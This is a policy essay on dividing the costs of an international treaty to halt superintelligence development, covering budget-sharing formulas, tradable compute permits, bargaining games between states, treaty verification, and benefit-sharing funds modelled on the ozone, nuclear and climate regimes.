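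The most important difference from climate policy is that a single breach could be enough for disaster. If a country makes 90% of the emissions cuts it should, the climate gets nearly 90% of the benefit, but if it stops nine out of ten dangerous training runs, the tenth could still kill everyone. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout "by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed to happen even once". If 20 countries were able to build superintelligence and each had an independent 99% chance of keeping to the rules, the chance that they all would is only 82%.

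Every country has to follow the same limits on dangerous AI training, and only the amount each pays can differ. Countries can't set their own limits the way they set their own emissions targets under the Paris Agreement, and a poor country can't be given a higher limit for having done less training in the past.

Equal shares of compute don't make sense for training either. Dividing the compute for one training run at the draft treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP equally among everyone on Earth would give each person about an eighth of a second on an H100. Equal shares of money, or of time on existing models, would be more useful.

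Protecting people's subsistence is less of a problem here than in climate policy, because nobody needs to train a frontier model to survive. But poor people could still be worse off if a ban on better algorithms kept AI services expensive.

### How the weights change the bill

The United Nations divides its regular budget mainly by ability to pay. It starts from each country's share of world income, reduces the shares of countries with low average incomes or heavy debts, and sets a minimum of 0.001% and a maximum of 22% of the budget. For 2025–27 the United States pays 22% and China about 20%.

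The Greenhouse Development Rights index, which the research group EcoEquity proposed in 2007, also takes responsibility into account. It gives ability to pay a weight of 60% and responsibility a weight of 40%. Its measure of ability to pay includes only income above $9,000 a person, so people below that level owe nothing wherever they live. Its measure of responsibility includes emissions since 1990. In 2007 the United States would have paid 34.3% of the total, the European Union 26.6%, China 7.0% and India 0.3%. China's share would be much larger today.

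A simple version of such an index is

share = w × responsibility + (1 − w) × ability to pay

where w is the weight on responsibility. Suppose an AI treaty divides the world into three groups. The United States and China have 70% of the responsibility and 45% of the ability to pay. Countries that supply chips or host data centres have 25% and 20%, and everyone else has 5% and 35%. (All these figures are invented, though the United States and China do have a bit under 45% of world income.) With equal weights, the first group pays the average of 70 and 45, which is 57.5%.

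| Rule | US and China | Suppliers and hosts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility only | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 80% responsibility, 20% ability | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| Equal weights | 57.5% | 22.5% | 20% |
| 40% responsibility, 60% ability | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Ability only | 45% | 20% | 35% |

The weights make little difference to the suppliers, whose share stays between 20% and 25%. They matter much more to everyone else, who would pay $500 million of a $10 billion annual budget if only responsibility counted and $3.5 billion if only ability to pay did.

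No calculation can show which weights are right. Oxfam's formula weighted responsibility and ability equally, and Page complains that Oxfam gave no argument for this. He thinks the Greenhouse Development Rights index is the best of the three approaches he compares, but he doesn't find its 60/40 split well explained either.

How the index combines the two scores also affects the shares. Page describes it as multiplying them rather than adding them. With the 40/60 weights, multiplying each group's scores (as responsibility^0.4 × ability^0.6) and rescaling the results to 100% would cut everyone else's share from 23% to about 18%. A rich country with no responsibility would pay nothing if the scores were multiplied, but a substantial amount if they were added.

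Exempting poor people has a similar effect. Suppose 15 of the 35 points of ability in the "everyone else" group are the income of people below the threshold. Exempting that income lowers the group's share under equal weights from 20% to about 14%. Exempting poor people's income is better than exempting whole countries. Oxfam's formula exempted any country that scored below 0.9 on the UN's Human Development Index. Portugal scored 0.904 in 2004 and 0.897 in 2005, so it would have gone from paying a full share to paying nothing.

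### Who would pay under the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a simpler rule. The members of the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would pay for the whole regular budget and decide between themselves how to split it. In the example above, those two countries would pay 100% and the other countries would pay nothing.

This is reasonable under the polluter-pays principle and very good for poor countries. It is less fair by ability to pay, because Switzerland and Norway would pay no more than Malawi. It also ties payment to decision-making power, since every Council member has a veto. A country outside the Council might prefer to pay something in exchange for a say in decisions. If the annual budget were $1 billion, the UN's minimum share of 0.001% would be $10,000 a year, which even very poor countries could afford.

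The United States and China could easily disagree about the split, and either could veto one it didn't like. If they used the ratio of their UN contributions, the United States would pay 52%. If they used computing power, based on the 2025 dataset in which the United States had 75% of the total and China 15%, the United States would pay 83%. On an annual budget of $1 billion, the difference is about $310 million.

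The rule also covers only the treaty's own organisation. Each country would have to find and register its large chip clusters, update the register at least every 90 days, and enforce the research ban at home. The draft has no provision for reimbursing poor countries for this work, so it falls short of Shue's principle that people without necessities shouldn't pay for their own cooperation. Paying these expenses from the regular budget would fix this cheaply, since most poor countries have few chips to register.

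The largest cost of a halt would be lost income, which wouldn't appear in any budget. Caney counts the benefits people give up by not polluting as part of the burden of dealing with climate change. By the same reasoning, the income countries lose should count towards their shares of the cost. With a hypothetical regular budget of $10 billion a year and lost income of $500 billion, we can compare what each group bears with its fair share under equal weights.

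| | US and China | Suppliers and hosts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $10bn | $0 | $0 |
| Lost income | $250bn | $100bn | $150bn |
| Total borne | $260bn | $100bn | $150bn |
| Fair share of $510bn | $293bn | $115bn | $102bn |
| Owes or is owed | Owes $33bn | Owes $15bn | Is owed $48bn |

The countries in the "everyone else" group would pay nothing towards the budget but would still bear $48 billion a year too much. A generous rule for funding inspectors makes the overall division of costs only slightly fairer if inspectors are only 2% of the total.

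### Tradable compute permits

Governments could also use a market to divide the costs. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes that a regulator limit the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers can trade. The proposal is modeled on the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47%.

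Christoph would adjust the number of permits a developer needs according to the risk. At $1 billion a permit, the permits for a training run that normally needs ten would cost $10 billion. They would cost $5 billion if independent evaluators judged the developer unusually safe and halved the requirement, or $20 billion if the evaluators doubled it. This would give developers a strong reason to invest in safety. It would also make the limit on total training less certain, because if every developer earned the discount, they could do twice as much training with the same permits.

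Who pays depends on how the permits are handed out. Suppose there are 100 permits a year, worth $1 billion each. After trading, developers in the United States and China use 90, those in supplier countries use five, and those everywhere else use five, in line with past use. The three groups of countries have 21%, 5% and 74% of the world's people. The table shows how much money each group would gain or lose in total.

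| How permits are allocated | US and China | Suppliers and hosts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, by past use | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Free, by population | −$69bn | $0 | +$69bn |
| Free, by population, minus 100 permits' worth of past use | −$138bn | $0 | +$138bn |
| Auction, each government keeps what its own developers pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Auction, everyone in the world gets an equal share of the money | −$69bn | $0 | +$69bn |
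| Auction, all the money goes to "everyone else" | −$90bn | −$5bn | +$95bn |

Auctioning permits isn't automatically fairer between countries than giving them away, because no money crosses a border if each government keeps what its own developers pay. Christoph wants to spend some of the revenue on auditing and safety testing in countries that lack them, which would bring the result closer to the last row.

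Within a country, the choice between free permits and an auction matters more. If governments give out free permits based on past use, American and Chinese developers receive $90 billion worth of them. If governments auction the permits, taxpayers get that money. Customers may pay the same price either way, because a developer that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it. European electricity companies got most of their early carbon permits free, but many still raised their prices and made large profits.

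Christoph warns against taking the comparison with carbon too far. Developers might split a large training run into smaller ones to avoid needing permits, and governments might use the monitoring to spy on companies. Trading is also dangerous in a way that it isn't for carbon, because one developer with a hundred permits can train a far more powerful model than a hundred developers with one each, while a hundred tonnes of carbon do the same harm however many companies emit them. A permit market would therefore still need a limit on each training run. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, no developer could buy the right to exceed that limit, so permits could help share the costs of a slowdown but would do little to share the costs of a halt.

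## How bargaining power decides who pays

In the example that weighed responsibility and ability to pay equally, countries outside the AI supply chain bore $48 billion a year more than their fair share, and no one is obliged to compensate them. Governments usually sign a treaty when they expect to do better inside it than outside, so what each one pays depends largely on what would happen if it refused. A state can hold out for better terms if it would do well without an agreement or if its refusal would badly hurt the others, and these conditions have little to do with who caused the danger.

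### When one holdout can undo everyone's effort

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where each landowner builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so making the others higher achieves nothing. Scott Barrett, another economist, later used the same idea to explain why some international problems are harder to solve than others. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n states, what they achieve together could depend on:

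- the total, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, as with cutting emissions
- the smallest effort, min(x₁, …, xₙ), as with eradicating smallpox
- the largest effort, max(x₁, …, xₙ), as with deflecting an asteroid

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, find all three kinds in AI safety. Shared testing standards need wide participation, monitoring has to cover every country where developers work, and a single breakthrough in making AI reliable could help everyone. A halt to superintelligence depends on the smallest effort, because one developer anywhere could defeat it.

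If a country that produces 1% of the world's emissions refuses to cut them, the world loses only about 1% of the benefit of global cuts, so nobody will pay the country much to cooperate. A state that could build superintelligence by itself has more bargaining power, because it could eliminate the whole benefit of a halt by refusing to join.

A state without chips or AI researchers can't undermine a halt on AI development. In disease control, the weakest link is often a poor country, which gives rich ones a selfish reason to pay for its clinics. The weakest link in a halt is more likely to be a rich or heavily armed state that doubts the danger, so the money would tend to go to that state.

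### A game with three states

Suppose state A leads in AI, B is close behind, and C is a poor country with no large computing clusters. A halt works only if both A and B stop. The table shows how much each state gains or loses compared with no halt, in billions of dollars a year. The figures are invented.

| | Value of the added safety | Cost of joining | Net result of joining | Result of staying out |
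|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | +60 | 0 (the halt collapses) |
| B | 50 | 60 | −10 | 0 (the halt collapses) |
| C | 5 | 8 | −3 | +5 (the halt holds anyway) |

B needs at least $10 billion to join, and A would pay up to $60 billion to keep the halt. If they split their combined gain of $50 billion evenly, A pays B $35 billion and each ends up $25 billion ahead. B gets this money even if it did nearly as much as A to create the danger.

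C would also lose by joining, but it has no threat to make. Its membership might be worth $2 billion to A, because labs could no longer move to C, but C would want at least $8 billion to join. A and B would spend less by threatening sanctions that would cost C $10 billion. Staying out would then leave C $5 billion worse off than if there had never been a halt, so it joins and loses $3 billion instead.

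Suppose C buys enough chips to break the halt. The others then need its cooperation, and if all three split the combined gain of $47 billion evenly, C ends up nearly $16 billion ahead. Being able to break the halt is worth almost $19 billion a year to C. Paying only the states that could break a halt therefore gives the rest a reason to acquire that ability. Something similar has happened with nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange fuel oil and two power reactors for North Korea in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme, while countries that had never started such a programme got no comparable deal.

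Several states with this power might together demand more than the total gain. If five each held out for a quarter of it, their demands would add up to 125% and there would be no halt. The threat of force would reduce what some could demand, since A and B might prefer bombing C's data centres to paying for them. That threat is much less useful against a state with nuclear weapons.

### When states would stop without being paid

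A state that thinks racing is too dangerous doesn't need a payment to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) works out when this would be true for two rival states that can each race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which harms both states. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers.

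They give a safe win a value of 1 and a safe loss a value of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is how bad a loss of control would be, on the same scale. Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and both are fairly confident that superintelligence can be built. The paper's equations then give three possibilities:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
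- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and would otherwise race.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If winning brings only half as much advantage (W = 0.5), the two thresholds fall to about 0.3 and 3.9. So a promise to share the benefits of superintelligence with the loser could make a pause easier to agree on, even if neither side pays the other beforehand.

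When one state is well ahead, it may want to pause while the other still wants to race. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, and C is 2, the same equations imply that the trailing state would need a payment worth about 9% of a safe win to pause, while the leader would gain about 37% of a safe win if it did. Any payment between those two values would leave both states better off, and the exact amount would depend on how well each side bargained.

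The model overstates the appeal of a pause because it assumes that a state which pauses and later wins faces no risk, which would require someone to solve the safety problem first. It also includes only two states, each choosing once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain. They think governments have become more worried about losing control of AI since 2023, and cite open letters, polls and the new AI safety institutes. But in *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI based on the paper, they accept that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

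### How long monitoring could hold an agreement together

If C is in the middle range, each country needs to know that the other has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long two countries would keep paying to verify this. In its scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress by picking up the leader's ideas. Both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and their compute keeps doubling every six months.

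A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less left to copy as it got closer to the leader. If it waited a year before cheating, it would have more chips and would need only 8.6 months, and after two years it would need 5.7 months. The leader would therefore have less time to notice and respond the later the follower cheated.

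Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Let w be the number of months available to catch a cheat. The agreement can hold if

ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≤ 1.5/27

The left side is the monitoring needed to make cheating not worth the risk, measured in expected detections per month if someone is cheating. The right side is the most monitoring that either country would pay for, at 27 per unit. The condition holds as long as w is at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months. The table shows how that date moves when one assumption changes.

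| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of the control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never starts |

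Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, not as estimates for real countries, and warns that the dates don't predict how long a treaty would last. The dates also change with the level of danger. Gan's main scenario is much riskier than the payoffs above imply, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that risk, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so nothing deters cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and it ends after 10.4.

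Deterring a country from cheating is also a weaker goal than stopping one that tries. If there were just enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% on the first day of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

The time available shrinks because compute keeps growing. If the two countries also stopped adding chips, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, however long the pause lasted. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council limit chip production, and such a limit would at least make the time shrink more slowly.

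A side payment could also help. If the leader would get 55% of the control after a race, the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat. Suppose the leader promised the follower 0.18, just over a tenth of the leader's own gain, if both kept to the pause until the end. By Gan's equations, cooperation could then last about 18 months instead of 10.8.

### Two vetoes

Scher and colleagues would give control to the states whose consent a halt requires. The United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, which might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", possibly the Netherlands or South Korea. The Council could amend the treaty for all members by consensus. Other members could recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join some Council discussions if invited, but they would have no vote.

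A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. It could still face sanctions or military force afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

One argument for this arrangement is speed. If someone finds a way to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, the treaty's technical body could lower the limits the same day, and the Council would have 30 days to confirm the change. If each Council member independently approved sensible proposals 90% of the time, 81% of them would pass with two members holding vetoes, but only 35% would pass with ten.

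Another argument is that neither the United States nor China is likely to sign a treaty that other countries could rewrite. *The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, compares the plan to wartime alliances between rivals. Britain and the Soviet Union fought together against Hitler, and the United States spent more than 40% of its GDP on the war at its peak. The essay grants that people may not see AI as such a clear threat, or as an external one. The comparison is also awkward for smaller countries, because in 1945 the American, British and Soviet leaders settled Poland's eastern border without the Polish government present.

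The main argument against the arrangement is that the people living outside the United States and China, about 79% of the world's population, would have no vote on the research ban they had to obey or the risk they would share if the halt failed. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world already has "little say" in how AI is built and governed. Blomquist and colleagues add that poorer countries can't be expected to accept this in exchange for promised abundance later, since they could miss both the early benefits and any influence over the rules.

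The vetoes would also let the United States and China block surprise inspections of their own data centres, since both must approve any such inspection. Brazil would have no such power. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. American and Chinese spies would still watch each other's countries, but a government without large intelligence agencies would have to trust both countries.

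Countries without a vote may also do less to enforce the halt. In a post about states that refuse to join, MIRI points out that they could host labs that members had banned, attract researchers, and undercut members' AI companies. It expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies. MIRI would offer them technical help and time on members' chips for useful work, and richer members would pay part of their costs. Countries that still refused could face bans on the AI services they export. However, the draft treaty only obliges the Council's members to fund its regular budget. Help with a poorer country's own monitoring would be voluntary, so richer members could withdraw it.

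One compromise would be to let the United States and China keep their vetoes over urgent matters, such as lowering a training limit, and give every member a vote on how to divide the costs. The two countries would lose some money, but they could still stop anyone from weakening the halt.

### What China and developing countries have asked for

In the main AI talks of 2025 and 2026, developing countries mostly asked for more AI and a larger role in governing it, rather than negotiating over a halt. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 called for a $60 billion fund to build up the continent's AI. In July, leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and better access to the technology for poorer countries. India made sharing computing power and other AI resources a theme of the summit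 it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026.

A halt would limit some of what poor countries want from AI, so their governments might reasonably ask for the rest in return. Cheap access to existing models, and to chips for running them, would suit many of them better than a seat at a review conference. The United States and China would also give up less by providing it than by letting more countries train frontier models, which the halt forbids anyway. But poor countries would have to bargain for this access together, since none of them could block a halt alone.

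China's position is harder to reconcile with the draft treaty. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained about chip shortages. The draft would give China secure access to chips and a veto over the regime, but most of the countries China says it wants to include would have no vote. The United States told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. A council of two might suit both governments better than their public positions suggest.

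## Paying countries to take part

Poor countries can win compensation when they bargain together and a treaty depends on their participation. India and China initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Neither had done much of the damage, but both were about to make many more refrigerators, which used these chemicals. They joined after richer members agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch to safer ones. Nobody has made a comparable offer for a halt to AI development, but earlier offers show which kinds of promises governments keep.

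### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, set up in 1991, pays developing countries the extra cost of doing without a banned chemical, officially called "agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory has to spend $600,000 on new equipment but will save $100,000 on coolant, the extra cost is $500,000. Many factories switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. When the protocol's members agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs too, they let those factories claim funding again, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

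Richer countries pay into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, and a board of seven richer and seven poorer countries decides how to spend the money. If the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of each group, so neither can outvote the other. The fund has usually had around $500 million for each three-year period. It had a record $965 million for 2024–26, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that $429 million of this came from the previous period.

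Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) by IGSD, an environmental group, gives the fund much of the credit. It also helped that members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty and that manufacturers found cheap substitutes.

Paying countries didn't prevent all cheating. In 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million to close its factories making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in yearly instalments that depended on outside checks. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these chemicals were rising again, and researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. A hidden training run releases no gas that neighbouring countries could detect, so an AI fund would depend much more on inspectors.

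Donors are also giving less. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, including $335 million carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. New contributions fell by almost a third, from $526 million to $360 million. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The shortfall hasn't done visible harm so far. Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first HFC targets and that the fund has approved $174.5 million for initial plans in 91 countries.

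### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offered technology instead of a fixed sum. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, members promised the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament.

Most of the direct help comes through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which trains staff and supplies equipment for things like cancer treatment and crop breeding. Although the agency's inspections are compulsory, governments contribute to its technical cooperation fund voluntarily. They give roughly €90 million a year, or around €600,000 for each of about 150 recipient countries.

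Developing countries have long complained that the nuclear powers kept their side of the bargain badly. In 1974 India, which had never signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main suppliers responded by restricting exports, including to countries that had signed and obeyed the rules. In 2008 they exempted India, which could then buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty. Countries that had given up the option of a bomb had reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

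Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. It's hard to say how much the promised technology helped. American pressure and military protection probably mattered more in South Korea and Taiwan, which both abandoned weapons programmes. The technology may even have done harm. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, although others dispute how strong the link is.

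### Money promised for climate change

In 2009 rich countries set a goal of providing $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. In return they expected meaningful action on emissions and openness about the results. Governments never agreed how much each donor owed or exactly what counted toward the goal.

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, counted $83 billion in 2020 and $116 billion in 2022, so the donors reached the goal two years late. About 69% of the public money in 2022 was loans. If a country borrows $100 million for ten years at 3% instead of 5%, the saving is worth about $15 million, but the donor can report $100 million. Oxfam made adjustments of this kind and estimated the real value of the 2022 money at no more than $35 billion.

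In 2024 governments set a new climate-finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries "taking the lead". Developing countries had wanted $1.3 trillion. The $300 billion can include private investment, and donors still have no fixed shares. New pledges of public money fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). Pledges often come in rounds, so one bad year may exaggerate the decline.

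The UN talks in Antalya that November ended without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU and say many developing countries would have accepted the text even though it was weak on finance. Governments also did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

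Countries that suffer climate disasters can apply to the loss and damage fund, which governments agreed to create in 2022. Rich countries insisted for years that such help must not imply legal liability, so they choose how much to pay. Nepal became the first country to receive a grant, after floods in August 2026 killed more than 1,400 people. The fund approved $20 million eight weeks later, but Nepal needs an estimated $4.71 billion to recover, according to Prokerala's *Loss and Damage Fund approves US$20 million for Nepal's flood-hit communities* (2026). The grant covers about 0.4% of that, and Awale notes in *Not the best climate for climate finance* that the approval was provisional and conditional.

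### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

Ecuador asked for compensation closer to what a country would want for giving up AI. In 2007 it offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of its reserves, under Yasuní National Park if other countries gave it $3.6 billion. That was half the revenue it expected to lose. The United Nations Development Programme helped run a trust fund, and donors would get certificates they could redeem if Ecuador drilled.

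Leaving the oil in the ground would have avoided 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Americas Quarterly, at a reasonable price of $9 a tonne. But by August 2013 Ecuador had spent $7.3 million on fundraising and received only $13 million, with another $116 million pledged, and President Rafael Correa ended the plan. "We weren't asking for charity," he said in a speech reported by PBS (2013).

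Donors hesitated with good reason, because a later government could still drill and other oil producers might ask for the same deal. Germany, which had shown early interest, backed away partly because it feared setting that precedent. An AI fund that paid countries for lost income would face similar doubts, since almost any government could say it had been about to build a large AI industry.

Ecuador's state oil company began pumping in 2016. Then, in 2023, 59% of Ecuadorians voted to stop, without any payment from abroad.

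### What countries could receive in an AI agreement

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) divide the benefits that could be shared into access to AI systems, the resources used to develop them, and money. They suggest that access could depend on following safety rules, much as help with nuclear technology depends on inspections.

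Access to existing models is probably the cheapest benefit to provide. A ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month in January 2025, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Governments could subsidise access, or companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does. But people in rich countries would be tempted to pretend they lived in poor ones to get the lower price, and some AI companies were already losing money.

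Members could also share computing power through a common pool, as European countries do with particle accelerators at CERN. Renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour would cost about $1.75 billion a year. If each chip wrote 500 words a second by serving many users at once, the pool could give a billion people about 4,300 words a day each. (Models that reason at length before answering would use up much of that.)

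The pool would need close supervision. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips working together could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. If the chips were split among 50 sites, each site would need about six days. Inspectors could also slow the connections between the chips.

Training people is useful, but a country can easily lose the benefit if they move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Courses for nurses, teachers and programmers who use AI in their work might keep more of the benefit in the country than courses for aspiring AI researchers.

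Money is the most flexible benefit because a government can spend it on what its people need most, which may be clean water rather than chatbots. The money could come from foreign aid, a global fund or AI companies. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, a company would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. If the threshold were 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year, a company with $200 billion in annual profits would owe nothing. A company might agree to this because it probably wouldn't have to pay and the promise would improve its reputation.

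Such promises need to be legally binding. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025, when it restructured to attract investment.

### Five objections to sharing the benefits

Dennis and colleagues consider five objections. One is that sharing may be redundant because AI is spreading anyway, since prices have fallen fast and people can download many models for free. But in early 2025, a software developer's moderate use of a leading model cost $18 a month, or about 17% of average income in Ethiopia, and a third of the world's people had no reliable internet. A halt that banned better algorithms would also slow the fall in prices. A country that gives something up for a treaty also has a claim to compensation even if its citizens can already use a chatbot.

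Sharing may also be intractable, since governments and companies would rather keep their money. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. The ozone fund shows that donors will pay for decades when the sums are small and they get something they want in return. There's no similar evidence for large sums. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet access and specialised tools for health or farming, which are useful even if nothing more ambitious follows.

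A more serious worry is that sharing increases risk by helping people misuse AI or adding new competitors to the race. A halt largely prevents the added competition, because nobody may train a frontier model, but it doesn't stop someone from using an existing model to plan a cyberattack. Companies can reduce that danger by keeping the model on their own computers and monitoring its use, and cloud providers can check what their customers' chips are doing. Giving money or building power lines instead avoids most of the added risk.

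Geopolitics limits what leading countries will share. Dennis and colleagues expect the most resistance to sharing when AI matters most strategically, and there is no full solution to this. Poor countries may still gain from the rivalry between the United States and China, since each wants to win customers who might otherwise choose the other. This could give them cheap access to ordinary office software, but not to a model that finds vulnerabilities in military networks.

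A halt strengthens the objection that such payments are coercive. Powerful countries could restrict a technology that others can buy today, then offer it back as a reward for taking part. The draft treaty comes close to this by promising chips to members. If hospitals later came to rely on a foreign model, the supplier's government could threaten to switch it off during a trade dispute.

Letting countries download models would protect them because nobody could take the models back, but it would also make it impossible to recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. Members could release older models outright, keep newer ones on monitored computers, and let an independent panel decide when to suspend access. This arrangement would protect a small country better than trusting the supplier, though a powerful supplier might ignore the panel.

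### What members could share during a halt

Members could keep sharing most of these benefits during a halt, but some could also help a secret project.

| Benefit | Could members share it during a halt? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use of existing models | Yes | People might use them for banned research |
| Chips for running models | Yes, at monitored sites | The same chips can train models |
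| Adapting models to local languages | Yes, within the training limits | Developers could disguise other training |
| Courses in using AI | Yes | Skilled people may emigrate |
| Electricity and internet access | Yes | Expensive and slow to build |
| Money | Yes | Donors can cut it |
| Cheaper ways to run models | Perhaps | Hidden chips could do more too |
| Better ways to train general models | No | This is the research the halt bans |

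Cheaper ways of running models are the hardest case. A clinic would benefit from them immediately, and Dennis and colleagues think research on running models could widen access without necessarily speeding up frontier development. But developers increasingly improve models by having them generate their own training data, so making models cheaper to run can also make them cheaper to train. A cautious option is to let the treaty's technical body approve particular improvements and release them to everyone at once.

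### Who pays when profits shrink

A halt reduces the profits that many people expect to fund compensation. Suppose AI companies would earn $400 billion a year without a halt and $100 billion with one. Under a halt, a 10% levy would raise $10 billion instead of $40 billion, while more countries would have losses to claim for. Paying the $48 billion a year owed to countries outside the supply chain in the earlier example would take nearly half of the companies' profits.

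The Windfall Clause would probably pay nothing during a halt, since no company could build the technology that was supposed to produce the windfall. It could still help sustain a halt, because a promised share of companies' later profits would give poorer countries a reason to wait for safe superintelligence instead of backing a project that broke the rules.

Dennis and colleagues also discuss a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. They see it as an advantage that the fund would grow as AI becomes more disruptive. But during a halt, the shares would fall when the fund most needed money, so a compensation fund for a halt should not hold AI shares.

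A fee on running existing models would provide more reliable revenue than a tax on profits, but unless poor countries were exempt, it would raise prices for the people it was meant to help. The most dependable source is ordinary taxation in the countries that want the halt. If the United States and China covered the whole $48 billion, it would cost each of their citizens about $27 a year. That is affordable, but $48 billion is 400 times the new money that donors have just agreed to give the ozone fund each year.

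### Testing a $7 billion fund

Suppose the members of an AI treaty set up a fund that spends $7 billion a year on poorer members:

- $300 million for registers, inspections and moving chips, at $2 million for each of 150 countries
- $1.8 billion for a shared pool of 100,000 H100s that run existing models at monitored sites
- $4.9 billion in grants for electricity, internet access and courses

Richer members would pay fixed contributions, and a board like the ozone fund's would divide the money. Each country would receive its share each year, after inspectors confirmed that it was complying with the treaty. Before the halt began, donors would also fund a $14 billion reserve, enough for two years of payments.

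The first item is the most likely to succeed. Like the ozone fund, it pays for specific expenses that auditors can check, and the amount per country is modest. Donors have a selfish reason to keep paying, because chips are easier to hide in a country that can't afford inspections.

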